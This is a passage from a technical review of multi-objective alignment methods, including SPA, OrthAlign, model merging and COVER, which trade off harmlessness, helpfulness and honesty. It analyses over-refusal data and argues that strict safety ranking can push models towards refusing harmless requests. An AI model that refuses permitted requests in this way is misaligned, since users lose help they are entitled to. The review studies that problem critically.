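A developer can also decide in advance which objective comes first. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) call this priority alignment, which means making sure a model meets a threshold on the primary goal, such as harmlessness or honesty, before optimizing it for helpfulness. They argue that fixed weights on the objectives can't adapt to how dangerous a request is, and that even a small loss of safety may be unacceptable in high-stakes cases. In one of their examples, a person asks what to do about thoughts of self-harm. A bare refusal would be safe in a narrow sense but might leave the person feeling dismissed, so helpfulness still matters once the answer is safe.

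Optimizing the goals strictly in sequence isn't practical for a large neural network. SPA instead builds the ranking into preference pairs, without human labels:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them on both goals.
2. It uses the answers and scores to write an improved answer, which it also scores.
3. SPA keeps the prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both goals and the scores vary by a moderate amount.
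4. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher primary score wins. The secondary score matters only if the primary scores are equal.
5. The model trains on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy and adjusts for answer length. Pairs with a larger difference in total score count for more.

The third step is meant to address a weakness in self-scoring. On 400 safety prompts, Mistral-7B's scores agreed much less with GPT-4o's when the researchers included prompts whose scores varied a lot.

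This procedure doesn't quite match the definition. Suppose one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 9. With a threshold of 8, both are safe enough and the second should win. SPA picks the first because the fourth step has no threshold, so even the smallest gain in harmlessness outweighs any loss of helpfulness.

The weighting in the last step creates a different problem. If one answer scores 9 and 5 on the two goals and another scores 5 and 9, the totals are equal, so the pair has a weight of zero. SPA then learns nothing from the pair, even though one answer is much safer. Pairs that include the improved answer avoid both problems, because that answer is better on both goals. With five original answers, these pairs make up five of the 15 possible pairs.

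Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct this way on harmlessness and honesty datasets. They report that both the primary goal and helpfulness improved, including on a dataset the models hadn't trained on, and that general ability held up. Some of the gain could come from learning to imitate improved answers, which would help under any ranking. Their baselines included averaging the weights of separately trained models, but not RACO or a weighted sum of DPO losses, so the study doesn't directly compare ranking with balancing during training.

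The approaches differ most clearly on a pair where the more helpful answer is less harmless. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, a weighted sum of DPO losses is minimized when the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the more harmless answer is better. Ranking gives the pair a single label, so DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 1. Because the single label produces only one gradient, RACO or GAPO would have no conflict to correct.

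Ranking harmlessness above helpfulness makes sense when no amount of helpfulness could make up for the harm, as with instructions for a weapon. It also means the developer doesn't have to choose weights. Balancing the two suits the many requests where the risk is slight and a more cautious answer would be much less useful. Strict ranking could push a model towards refusing these requests, particularly if refusals always get the highest harmlessness score.

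A limit on harm, as in Safe RLHF, lies between the two approaches because harmlessness takes priority only until the model meets the limit. This was a drawback with Mistral-7B, where Safe RLHF left the share of harmless answers almost unchanged at 68.4%. The researchers suspect that the weight on harmlessness fell quickly because the model already nearly met the limit on average cost. A developer who wanted safer answers would have had to set a stricter limit.

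## Separating objectives in the weights

A developer can try to keep each objective's weight changes separate instead of looking for a step that suits every objective. OrthAlign trains for one objective after another and restricts each later update to directions that earlier updates didn't use. Model merging trains a separate model for each objective and then combines their weight changes. Both have reduced interference in experiments, but changes that are separate in the weights can still affect the same behaviour.

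### How OrthAlign restricts later training

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, first train a model for harmlessness with LoRA, which adds a matrix ΔW to each weight matrix it covers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits such a matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the layer's input points along *v*ᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ and adds it to the layer's output along *u*ᵢ. The *u* vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the *v* vectors. Lin and colleagues used LoRA matrices of rank 16, so at most 16 singular values are above zero, and harmlessness training can have changed each matrix's output along at most 16 directions. In Llama-3-8B, that output has between 1,024 and 14,336 dimensions, depending on the matrix.

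Training for the next objective then works as follows:

1. Choose *k* output directions that the first update didn't use and put them in a matrix *Û*.
2. Form the projection *P* = *ÛÛ*ᵀ, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in those directions.
3. At each step, replace the new loss's gradient *G* with *PG*.
4. Keep the update's largest singular value below a fixed limit.

Suppose a layer has three output directions. Harmlessness training used the first, and the method lets the next objective use only the second. A column (3, 4, 5) of the new objective's gradient then becomes (0, 4, 0).

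The projection also blocks changes that would strengthen the earlier objective, as does Mahmoud and colleagues' protection for refusal features. Lin and colleagues treat any nonzero dot product between two objectives' gradients as interference, even a positive one, for which PCGrad would leave the gradients unchanged.

To choose *k*, the method tests the free directions before training. It sets their singular values to the average of the 16 in use and measures how much of the harmlessness reward is left. By default, at least two thirds must remain. In a test on 3,000 examples, the average reward fell from 3.72 to 2.50 with 12 extra directions and to 1.83 with 26, so the default would allow 12. The singular values don't help in choosing which 12 to use, because they are zero for every unused direction of a rank-16 update.

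### The stability claim

Lin and colleagues base a claim about stability on the limit in the fourth step. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can lengthen an input. If each of *T* updates has a largest singular value of at most τ, the layer's largest singular value can grow by at most *T*τ. They contrast this linear growth with the exponential growth they say repeated updates can cause.

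The bound is correct, but it follows from the size limit alone and would hold even if every update pointed the same way. It also covers only one layer. The effects of successive layers multiply, so linear growth in each doesn't give linear growth for the whole model. Even if a layer amplifies its input only moderately, the model can still stop refusing.

A second theorem is meant to show that harmlessness survives later training. It defines a safety score for which higher is better, then proves that an update can raise the score only slightly, which doesn't prevent the score from falling a lot. The proof makes more sense if the score is a loss. Later training can then do little harm as long as the safety gradient lies entirely within the protected directions and the loss curves only gently in the others. However, the protected directions in the theorem are those in which safety is most sensitive,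 and these may differ from the ones the algorithm protects, which are those that harmlessness training used.

### OrthAlign's results

Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3 and Mistral-7B models for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. They measured the share of harmless answers on AdvBench, the win rate on the AlpacaEval helpfulness test and accuracy on TruthfulQA. The table shows results when the helpfulness and truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback. RSDPO, which uses a reward model to select pairs of sampled answers, was the strongest alternative on average.

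| Model | Training | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.4% | 50.0% |
| | DPO in sequence | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| | RSDPO | 80.6% | 71.9% | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| | OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Mistral | Before preference training | 20.2% | 26.8% | 43.0% | 30.0% |
| | DPO in sequence | 27.1% | 72.9% | 66.6% | 55.5% |
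| | RSDPO | 71.9% | 73.2% | 63.3% | 69.5% |
| | OrthAlign | 78.0% | 75.5% | 65.3% | 72.9% |

The abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference version of *OrthAlign* reports maximum improvements of 34.61% to 50.89% and an average overall improvement of 13.96%. The two maximum figures are the differences in harmlessness between OrthAlign and sequential DPO, in percentage points. OrthAlign's average score was 3.0 to 5.8 points higher than that of the best alternative in each setting, including two settings with HelpSteer2 data.

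Nearly all of OrthAlign's advantage over sequential DPO was in harmlessness, the first objective and therefore the most protected. With HelpSteer2 data, it scored 4 to 6 points lower than sequential DPO on helpfulness.

Protection was much weaker when the researchers reversed the order and trained helpfulness first. DPO on helpfulness alone gave Llama-3 a win rate of 77.2%, but this fell to 61.9% after harmlessness training with OrthAlign. In the usual order, harmlessness fell only from 90.4% to 88.1%. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to order because the two orders gave similar averages (79.6% and 77.3%), but the averages don't show the 15-point loss in helpfulness, which the projection was supposed to protect.

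A narrower update might also do less damage because it changes the weights less. The study doesn't compare its method with training in the same number of random directions or at a smaller learning rate, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from avoiding the directions that harmlessness used.

Changing the training data has since worked better. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that many safety prompts leave little room for a helpful answer. They combined such prompts with other kinds of requests and replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these combined examples. This raised the Llama-3 average to 83.0%, compared with 75.2% for OrthAlign. Two existing methods that train on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data averaged 82.0% on those two goals, compared with 79.0% for OrthAlign.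 Ordinary DPO on the same mixture reached only 63.6%, so mixing the data isn't enough by itself.

### Averages, masks and singular vectors

Model merging starts with several copies of one model and trains each for a different objective. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, θᵢ the weights after training for objective *i*, and Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ the change. The simplest merge is a weighted average:

θ = θ₀ + Σ *w*ᵢΔᵢ, where the *w*ᵢ add up to 1

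Suppose honesty training changes two weights by (2, 3) and refusal training changes them by (−2, 1). Averaging the two changes equally gives (0, 2), so the first weight keeps its original value and both objectives lose whatever they gained from changing it.

Other methods drop some entries before combining the changes:

θ = θ₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ ⊙ Δᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. TIES drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, while DARE drops changes at random. If a mask removes honesty's change to the first weight, the merged change becomes (−1, 2). The mask then favours refusal at that weight, which keeps half of refusal's change and moves in the opposite direction to honesty's.

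TSVM works on whole matrices. It applies SVD to each model's change, keeps the *k* largest parts, and replaces the singular vectors with the closest set in which the different models' vectors are at right angles:

*W* = *W*₀ + Σ *Ũ*ᵢ*S*ᵢ*Ṽ*ᵢᵀ

where *S*ᵢ holds the singular values and the tildes mark the adjusted vectors. For example, if honesty has the output vector (1, 0) and refusal has (−0.6, 0.8), the closest perpendicular pair is about (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.32, 0.95). The overlap is gone, but each vector has turned 18 degrees from the direction its own training chose.

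Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* that this kind of distortion is hard to avoid when features overlap in the weights. They instead use a sparse autoencoder to translate the weight changes into a much larger set of features and merge them there. In their hardest test, with four tasks, this improved results by 2.78% over the best alternative, but none of their tasks was a safety goal.

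### Merging compared with mixing data

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 existing merging methods with three ways of mixing data. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by the goals the labels covered. They trained one model per group with DPO for merging, and one model on a selection from all ten datasets for mixing.

The honesty score is the share of answers without hallucinations. The harmlessness score is the average of Salad-Bench, which counts safe answers, and OR-Bench, which counts how often a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. The table shows how training for one goal changed each score, in percentage points.

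| Model | Trained for | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Helpfulness | +0.9 | +1.5 | −1.3 | +15.1 |
| | Honesty | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| | Harmlessness | 0.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpfulness | +0.8 | −1.6 | −3.2 | +6.0 |
| | Honesty | −1.1 | +3.0 | +5.9 | −13.9 |
| | Harmlessness | +0.2 | −3.2 | +7.4 | −5.1 |

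Yang and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training benefits all three goals, while honesty and harmlessness weaken each other. However, helpfulness training did not benefit honesty on Mistral, and the finding that honesty training weakens harmlessness depends on the combined harmlessness score. Honesty training made both models safer on Salad-Bench, and lowered the combined score only because they refused more harmless requests. Helpfulness training made them less safe on Salad-Bench but raised the combined score, because they refused fewer harmless requests. The safety gain from honesty training also differs from the experiments in which steering Llama-3 towards truthful answers made it comply with more harmful requests. Harmlessness training did reduce honesty on Mistral, but on Llama-3 the drop was less than one answer in 500.

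RESM, the researchers' own method, extends TSVM to weight each model's change by its share of unusually large entries and to let *k* vary between layers. The next table gives scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in that order. The gain is the average percentage improvement across the three. Hummer, the best data-mixing method, filters out conflicting preference data.

| Method | Llama-3 scores | Llama-3 gain | Mistral scores | Mistral gain |
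|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8, 53.5, 59.1 | – | 41.7, 62.2, 76.4 | – |
| Hummer | 60.4, 55.6, 73.2 | 10.2% | 42.5, 62.1, 78.6 | 1.5% |
| Simple average | 59.6, 57.8, 66.6 | 7.4% | 42.4, 60.6, 77.2 | 0.0% |
| TSVM | 59.3, 56.2, 78.6 | 13.0% | 43.0, 61.1, 80.9 | 2.5% |
| RESM | 59.6, 58.2, 79.6 | 15.0% | 43.2, 61.5, 82.3 | 3.4% |

RESM's reported advantage of 2% to 5% over data mixing is its gain minus Hummer's. The advantage may be slightly larger on Llama-3, because Hummer's two harmlessness results average 71.1, not the reported 73.2, which lowers Hummer's overall gain to about 9%.

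More than three quarters of RESM's gain on Llama-3 came from harmlessness, and all of that came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The share of these requests that the model answered rose from 27.0% to 69.3%, while the share of safe answers on Salad-Bench fell slightly, from 91.2% to 89.9%. Less over-refusal helps users, but it doesn't reduce harm. On Mistral, RESM improved both results but left honesty slightly below the starting model's.

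The results don't show that merging in general beats mixing. Of the 12 older methods, only TSVM clearly beat Hummer on both models. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, selecting data with RSDPO gave a higher average than TSVM in three of four settings. Yang and colleagues trained all the weights, while Lin's team used LoRA, and this difference could matter.

### Why orthogonal changes can still interfere

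OrthAlign and TSVM both assume that orthogonal changes leave each other's effects intact, but this can fail. Suppose a layer has two outputs, both zero at first, and the next layer triggers a refusal only if the first output is larger than the second. Harmlessness training raises the first output by 2 on harmful requests, so the model refuses. Helpfulness training then raises the second by 3. The changes (2, 0) and (0, 3) are orthogonal, and the first output is still 2, but the model now answers because the second output is larger.

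The projection misses this because refusal depends on the difference between the outputs, while harmlessness training changed only one of them. OrthAlign's reward check could catch the problem, which appeared in its results when harmlessness reward fell by a third after the method strengthened 12 directions, all orthogonal to the original update. Lin and colleagues note that directions with a negligible effect at first can become important once training changes them. Bhandari and colleagues also found that safety can fall despite near-orthogonal updates.

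Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested the assumption directly in an image generator. They trained LoRA matrices for 30 visual concepts and combined them in pairs. One method randomly switched off parts of each concept's contribution. Another also ensured that the remaining parts never overlapped, which made them exactly orthogonal. In 1,740 comparisons, people preferred the orthogonal version to the random one 52.7% of the time, so orthogonality itself made little difference. They preferred simple addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, mainly because switching parts off reduced image quality. Combining visual concepts may not be a close guide to combining safety goals.

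Other evidence favours orthogonality. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that encouraging orthogonal weight changes during training reduces interference when the changes are later added. Timing could explain the difference, because a model restricted during training can find another way to learn its task, while a restriction imposed afterwards can only alter what the model has already learned.

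Free directions can also run out. With 16 directions per objective, a layer with 4,096 outputs has room for 256 objectives in theory, but the practical limit in OrthAlign seems much lower. As the researchers increased the number of directions open to helpfulness from 12 to 26, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3%. Helpfulness hardly changed beyond 14 directions, so the extra ones reduced safety with little benefit. Each further objective would also have to avoid the directions of all earlier ones, and the experiments tested no more than three objectives.

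Merging can reach the limit sooner because models trained without LoRA change many more directions. A layer with *d* outputs has room for only *d* orthogonal vectors. RESM keeps between 0.2*d* and 0.8*d* directions from each model, so five models fill the layer even at the minimum. In practice, RESM would probably keep the maximum in every layer. It sets the number of directions kept, *k*, according to the share of weights that changed by less than 0.1, and at Yang and colleagues' learning rates, a weight would need roughly 200,000 steps to change that much. Five models would then need 4*d* orthogonal directions, so some overlap must remain.

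### Training, storage and later additions

| | Mixing data | OrthAlign | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One run on all the data | One run per objective, in sequence | One run per objective, in parallel |
| Extra storage | All the training data | Earlier updates and some earlier data | The starting model and one set of changes per objective |
| Adding an objective | Retrain on old and new data | One more run, with fewer free directions | One more run, then merge again |
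| Changing priorities | Retrain | Retrain | Merge again with new weights |

Merging doesn't save much training at first. The five models together process about as many examples as one model trained on all ten datasets, and Yang and colleagues chose each of the five from several runs with different settings. Unlike PCGrad, none of the three approaches needs a separate gradient for every objective at each training step.

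Storage depends mostly on whether the developer uses LoRA. Five full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while five sets of rank-16 LoRA matrices take about 0.4 gigabytes.

The clearest advantage of merging is that a developer can add or remove an objective without retraining for the others. Merging with RESM also produced larger overall gains than sequential training: 14.6% on Llama-3 and 2.8% on Mistral, compared with 12.2% and 0.4% after three stages of DPO on different goals. But the developer can't fully predict a merged model's behaviour from the separate models, and so has to repeat the safety tests after every merge.

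## Nine methods compared in reinforcement learning

Developers who train a model on all their objectives in one run still have to decide how to combine them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine ways of doing this in reinforcement learning. With every method, some models got worse on one objective while improving on others. Most of the objectives were accuracy, clarity and brevity, so the results bear on safety only indirectly.

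### Methods, models and rewards

Five of the methods work on the rewards:

- **Linear** is a weighted sum with equal weights.
- **Dynamic**, from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, shifts weight during training towards the objectives that contribute most to overall improvement.
- **Lagrangian** maximizes one reward while requiring minimum scores on the others, much as Safe RLHF does.
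- **Smooth Tchebycheff** favours the objectives furthest below their best result so far.
- **PAMA** adapts MGDA's calculation to language models.

The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) work on the objectives' gradients or losses. The study leaves out PCGrad and CAGrad.

The nine models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The six datasets are MATH-500 and GSM8K (mathematics), MBPP (short programs), IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints), XSum (news summaries) and PKU-SafeRLHF. Lu and Jiang compare all the methods only on MATH-500 and IFEval. On the other four datasets, they report only Linear and their own method, COVER.

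On MATH-500, each reward is 0 or 1. Accuracy requires the right final answer. Clarity requires a final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list. Conciseness requires an answer shorter than the average length of all the answers the model has produced so far in training, so the limit falls as the answers get shorter.

Lu and Jiang say an objective suffers interference if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of the range it covered in training, and by more than the usual noise between steps, while another objective improves after that peak. They chose 15% after seeing that runs trained for accuracy alone lost at most 11% of the range, while the joint runs they compared them with lost 23% to 45%. An objective that levels off below what it would have reached if trained alone doesn't count.

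### Accuracy on MATH-500

Lu and Jiang tested the nine methods and COVER on three small models, for a total of 30 runs. They used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Interference appeared in 19 runs, 18 of them on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and one on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The pattern was much the same with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt and limits the size of each model update.

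On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, accuracy started at 48%. Under every method except PAMA, it peaked at 53% to 58% within 200 steps, then fell to between 38% and 46%. Answers shrank from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340. PAMA hardly changed the model and met the definition only because of a four-point drop.

The next table shows what each objective did by itself on the base version.

| Trained for | Final accuracy | Drop from peak (points) | Clarity | Conciseness | Answer length (tokens) |
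|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 2.0% | – | 3.0% | 100% | 989 |
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 5.9 | 89.3% | 59.7% | 505 |
| Clarity | 13.4% | 34.9 | 94.8% | 0.7% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.0% | 15.3 | 0.0% | 100% | 2 |
| All three (Linear) | 35.9% | 14.1 | 99.2% | 96.9% | 113 |

Joint training lowered accuracy by 17.6 points compared with training for accuracy alone, but it raised conciseness by 37 points and clarity by 10, so with equal weights the total score was higher. The comparison is rough because each run has its own threshold for conciseness. The lower accuracy may simply be the result of maximizing the weighted sum. Training for conciseness alone produced two-token answers, none of them correct, which suggests that some of the trade-off is real. The study doesn't show whether this model could be as accurate in 113 tokens as in 505.

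On IFEval, as in the 2022 comparisons, a plain weighted sum (Linear) was hard to beat. Helpfulness was measured by word count, with full marks at 150 words, so it conflicted with conciseness. Only Linear, Dynamic and COVER scored above 0.69 on all three measures, and they were within 0.03 of one another on each. MGDA got full marks for helpfulness but scored 0.541 for following constraints, compared with 0.693 for Linear. Tchebycheff collapsed to one-token answers, and PAMA collapsed to answers of the maximum length.

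### The one safety dataset

PKU-SafeRLHF supplied the study's only safety objective, harmlessness. Lu and Jiang trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on it along with conciseness and helpfulness, both measured by word count. The objectives did not interfere under Linear, where helpfulness rose from 0.390 to 0.717 while harmlessness stayed at 0.999 and conciseness at 1.000.

This result provides almost no evidence about safety. The harmlessness score comes from a classifier that detects toxic language, so polite instructions for committing a crime could score close to 1. Lu and Jiang note that the classifier doesn't measure unsafe compliance and that the score had little room to change.

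### The covariance law

To explain the declines, Lu and Jiang worked out how a small training step affects each objective. Take one prompt, and let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*. Let *s*(*y*) be that answer's combined score and *r*(*y*) its reward on one objective. An idealized step chooses new probabilities that maximize the average score minus a penalty, which is 1/η times their KL divergence from the old ones. The solution is

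*p*⁺(*y*) = *p*(*y*) e^(η*s*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. When η is small, the exponential is about 1 + η*s*(*y*) and *Z* is about 1 + η*s̄*, where *s̄* is the average score. So

*p*⁺(*y*) ≈ *p*(*y*) [1 + η(*s*(*y*) − *s̄*)]

Multiplying by *r*(*y*) and adding up over all answers gives

change in average *r* ≈ η × [average of *rs* − (average of *r*)(average of *s*)] = η Cov(*r*, *s*)

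The error shrinks with η², and averaging over prompts gives the full law. An objective improves if the model's own answers that score well overall also tend to score well on that objective.

This closely resembles the rule for gradients. With two rewards and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the covariance of the first reward with the combined score is *w*₁Var(*r*₁) + *w*₂Cov(*r*₁, *r*₂). The first objective falls only if its covariance with the second is negative and larger in size than its own variance, once both are weighted. This happens more easily when the first reward varies little between answers, just as a short gradient is more easily outweighed by a long one.

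### An example with two answers

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a maths problem. One is correct but long and has no clear steps. The other is short, neatly numbered and wrong. With a weight of one third on each objective, the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. If the model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

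0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.053

With η = 0.3, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 1.6 points, which matches the exact calculation. Each step multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 1.105. After 14 steps the wrong answer is more common, and after 50 steps accuracy is below 3%. The combined score rises throughout, from 0.40 to 0.66.

Giving accuracy a weight above one half would reverse this but make answers less clear and concise. The better solution is a third answer that is short, clear and correct. It would eventually dominate even with equal weights, but only if the model already gives it sometimes, because the step can't raise an answer's probability from zero.

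How far accuracy falls depends heavily on how often the model initially gives the third answer. If that answer starts at 10%, taken from the long correct one's share, accuracy dips from 80% to 73% and then recovers. If it starts at 0.1%, accuracy drops to 22% before recovering. A real training run might never recover from that larger drop, since a sample of 16 answers would include the good third answer less than 2% of the time.

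### Declines that the law misses

Lu and Jiang also measured the cosine similarity between each pair of objectives' gradients on the three small models. The cosines were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero during training. They therefore found interference without the strong gradient conflict that PCGrad and similar rules are meant to correct.

The covariance law doesn't fully explain the declines either. If no two gradients oppose each other, a small step against their sum shouldn't make any objective worse, and the covariances also suggest that it shouldn't. Yet accuracy fell on the base Qwen2.5-1.5B, even though its covariance with the training signal was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. Lu and Jiang list two other exceptions where the average covariance was positive. The pass rate on MBPP fell from 56.5% to 42.4%, and coverage on XSum, which measures overlap with a reference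 summary, fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

The law is better at tracking improvement. On GSM8K, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 while accuracy rose from 8% to 90%, and 0.009 after accuracy levelled off.

Part of the mismatch may come from the data, since the law concerns the prompts used in training and the declines are in test results. The derivation also adjusts each prompt's answers separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and conciseness 0.4, and the model gives a long and a short answer equally often to each of two problems:

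- On the easy problem, both answers are right, so the short one scores 1.0 and the long one 0.6.
- On the hard problem, only the long answer is right, so it scores 0.6 and the short one 0.4.

Accuracy's covariance is zero on the easy problem and positive on the hard one. But the easy problem favours short answers by 0.4, while the hard one favours long answers by only 0.2. If one weight controls length on both, answers get shorter and accuracy falls. The accuracy and conciseness gradients conflict in this example, so it can't by itself explain cosines near zero. Noisy batches could explain them, as in the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues.

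A third possibility is that the damage builds up across steps. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, trained models on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following together. The gradients had a positive cosine in nine of 16 controlled trials, but some of those nine still did substantial damage. The damage correlated more strongly with how much each update raised the probability of tokens that the previous update had lowered (0.40) than with the gradient measure (−0.19). The evidence is thin because there were so few trials, and the 95% interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.69.

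### Why the model matters

Accuracy also fell in three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Base dropped from a peak of 67% to 51%, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 50% at the start to 38%, and Ministral-8B from 74% to 51%. Qwen3-8B-Base, however, improved from 31% to 80% on MATH-500 and from 49% to 95% on a set of algebra problems, and its answers became shorter and clearer. In the earlier study by Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B also reached about 83% on MATH-500 with fixed weights.

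Answer length may be the simplest clue to why some models lost accuracy. At the end of training, Qwen3-8B-Base's answers were still about 650 tokens long, while those of the models that lost accuracy had shrunk to about 100. This doesn't explain why Qwen3's answers stayed longer.

Lu and Jiang suggest an explanation based on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only when the combined score is close to its maximum, so training that satisfies it can't stall at a poor solution. They prove that the condition is easier to meet when the model already often gives the best-scoring answer, and when the gradients from an answer's individual tokens reinforce one another. The same method could therefore succeed on one model and stall on another.

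Lu and Jiang acknowledge that the theorem concerns the combined score, which can rise while accuracy falls. Its condition is also extremely hard to meet. By their formula, a model that writes 100-token answers can meet it only if it already gives the single best answer, word for word, more than one time in six. The proof also mistakenly applies a bound for one token to the gradient of a whole answer, and correcting this raises the requirement to more than half the time. Some of the terms take too much computation for modern language models, so Lu and Jiang offer the theorem mainly as an explanatory framework. They also tried a training method based on an approximation to it, but did not get the gains they wanted.

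### COVER

The study's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance gets too low. At each step, it does the following:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, and compute the covariance between each reward and the weight that the update gives each answer.
2. Average over the prompts, then smooth the result over recent steps.
3. If an objective is below its target, raise the logarithm of its weight by 0.05 times the shortfall.

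For example, if accuracy has a target of 0.40 and a smoothed covariance of 0.10, its weight rises by about 1.5% in one step. COVER doesn't need a separate gradient for each objective, so it adds little computation.

The table shows the effect of accuracy's target on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. A target of zero is the same as Linear.

| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Conciseness | Answer length (tokens) |
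|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 35.8% | 95.9% | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 97.9% | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 94.6% | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 38.3% | 86.3% | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 85.9% | 189 |

The highest target raised final accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered conciseness by 10. The default target, 0.15, didn't help. Lu and Jiang had presented the method as an effective remedy in the paper's first version, from February 2026, under another name and with the same target for accuracy.

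With targets of 0.20 or more, accuracy's covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised its weight at every step. A larger fixed weight might have worked as well, but the study didn't try that on MATH-500. On IFEval, the researchers fixed the weights at COVER's averages, and constraint following was 0.676, compared with 0.714 for COVER. They take this as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. But the fixed weights did better on helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729), so the difference may just reflect different trade-offs between the two goals.

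The best target for the small model, 0.40, worked poorly for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. By step 210, average accuracy was 16.0% with that target, compared with 30.7% for Linear and 45.7% with a target of 0.10. Results for Linear and the 0.40 target also varied widely between runs.

COVER reduced the drop in MBPP's pass rate from 14.1 points to 9.0, but conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. It didn't keep coverage from collapsing on XSum, where summaries shrank to about four tokens. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only to 35%. Lu and Jiang conclude that COVER can slow a gradual decline, with a loss of conciseness, but can't reverse a collapse.

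Correcting for correlated rewards can also cause problems. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, 2026) removed the correlation between rewards before combining them, so that shared variation wouldn't count more than once. This can give one of the original rewards a negative weight. When two rewards were nearly identical, training lowered the one with the smaller weight. On a tool-use task with three rewards, the method scored 3.8% higher than a standard alternative in training but slightly lower on new examples.

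COVER's result on PKU-SafeRLHF may be the most troubling for safety training. Harmlessness was already at its ceiling, so almost every answer got the same score and the covariance was close to zero. COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step until it made up 71% of the total, with no effect on the score. Low covariance can mean that an objective needs more weight or that it can't improve further, and COVER raises the weight in both cases.
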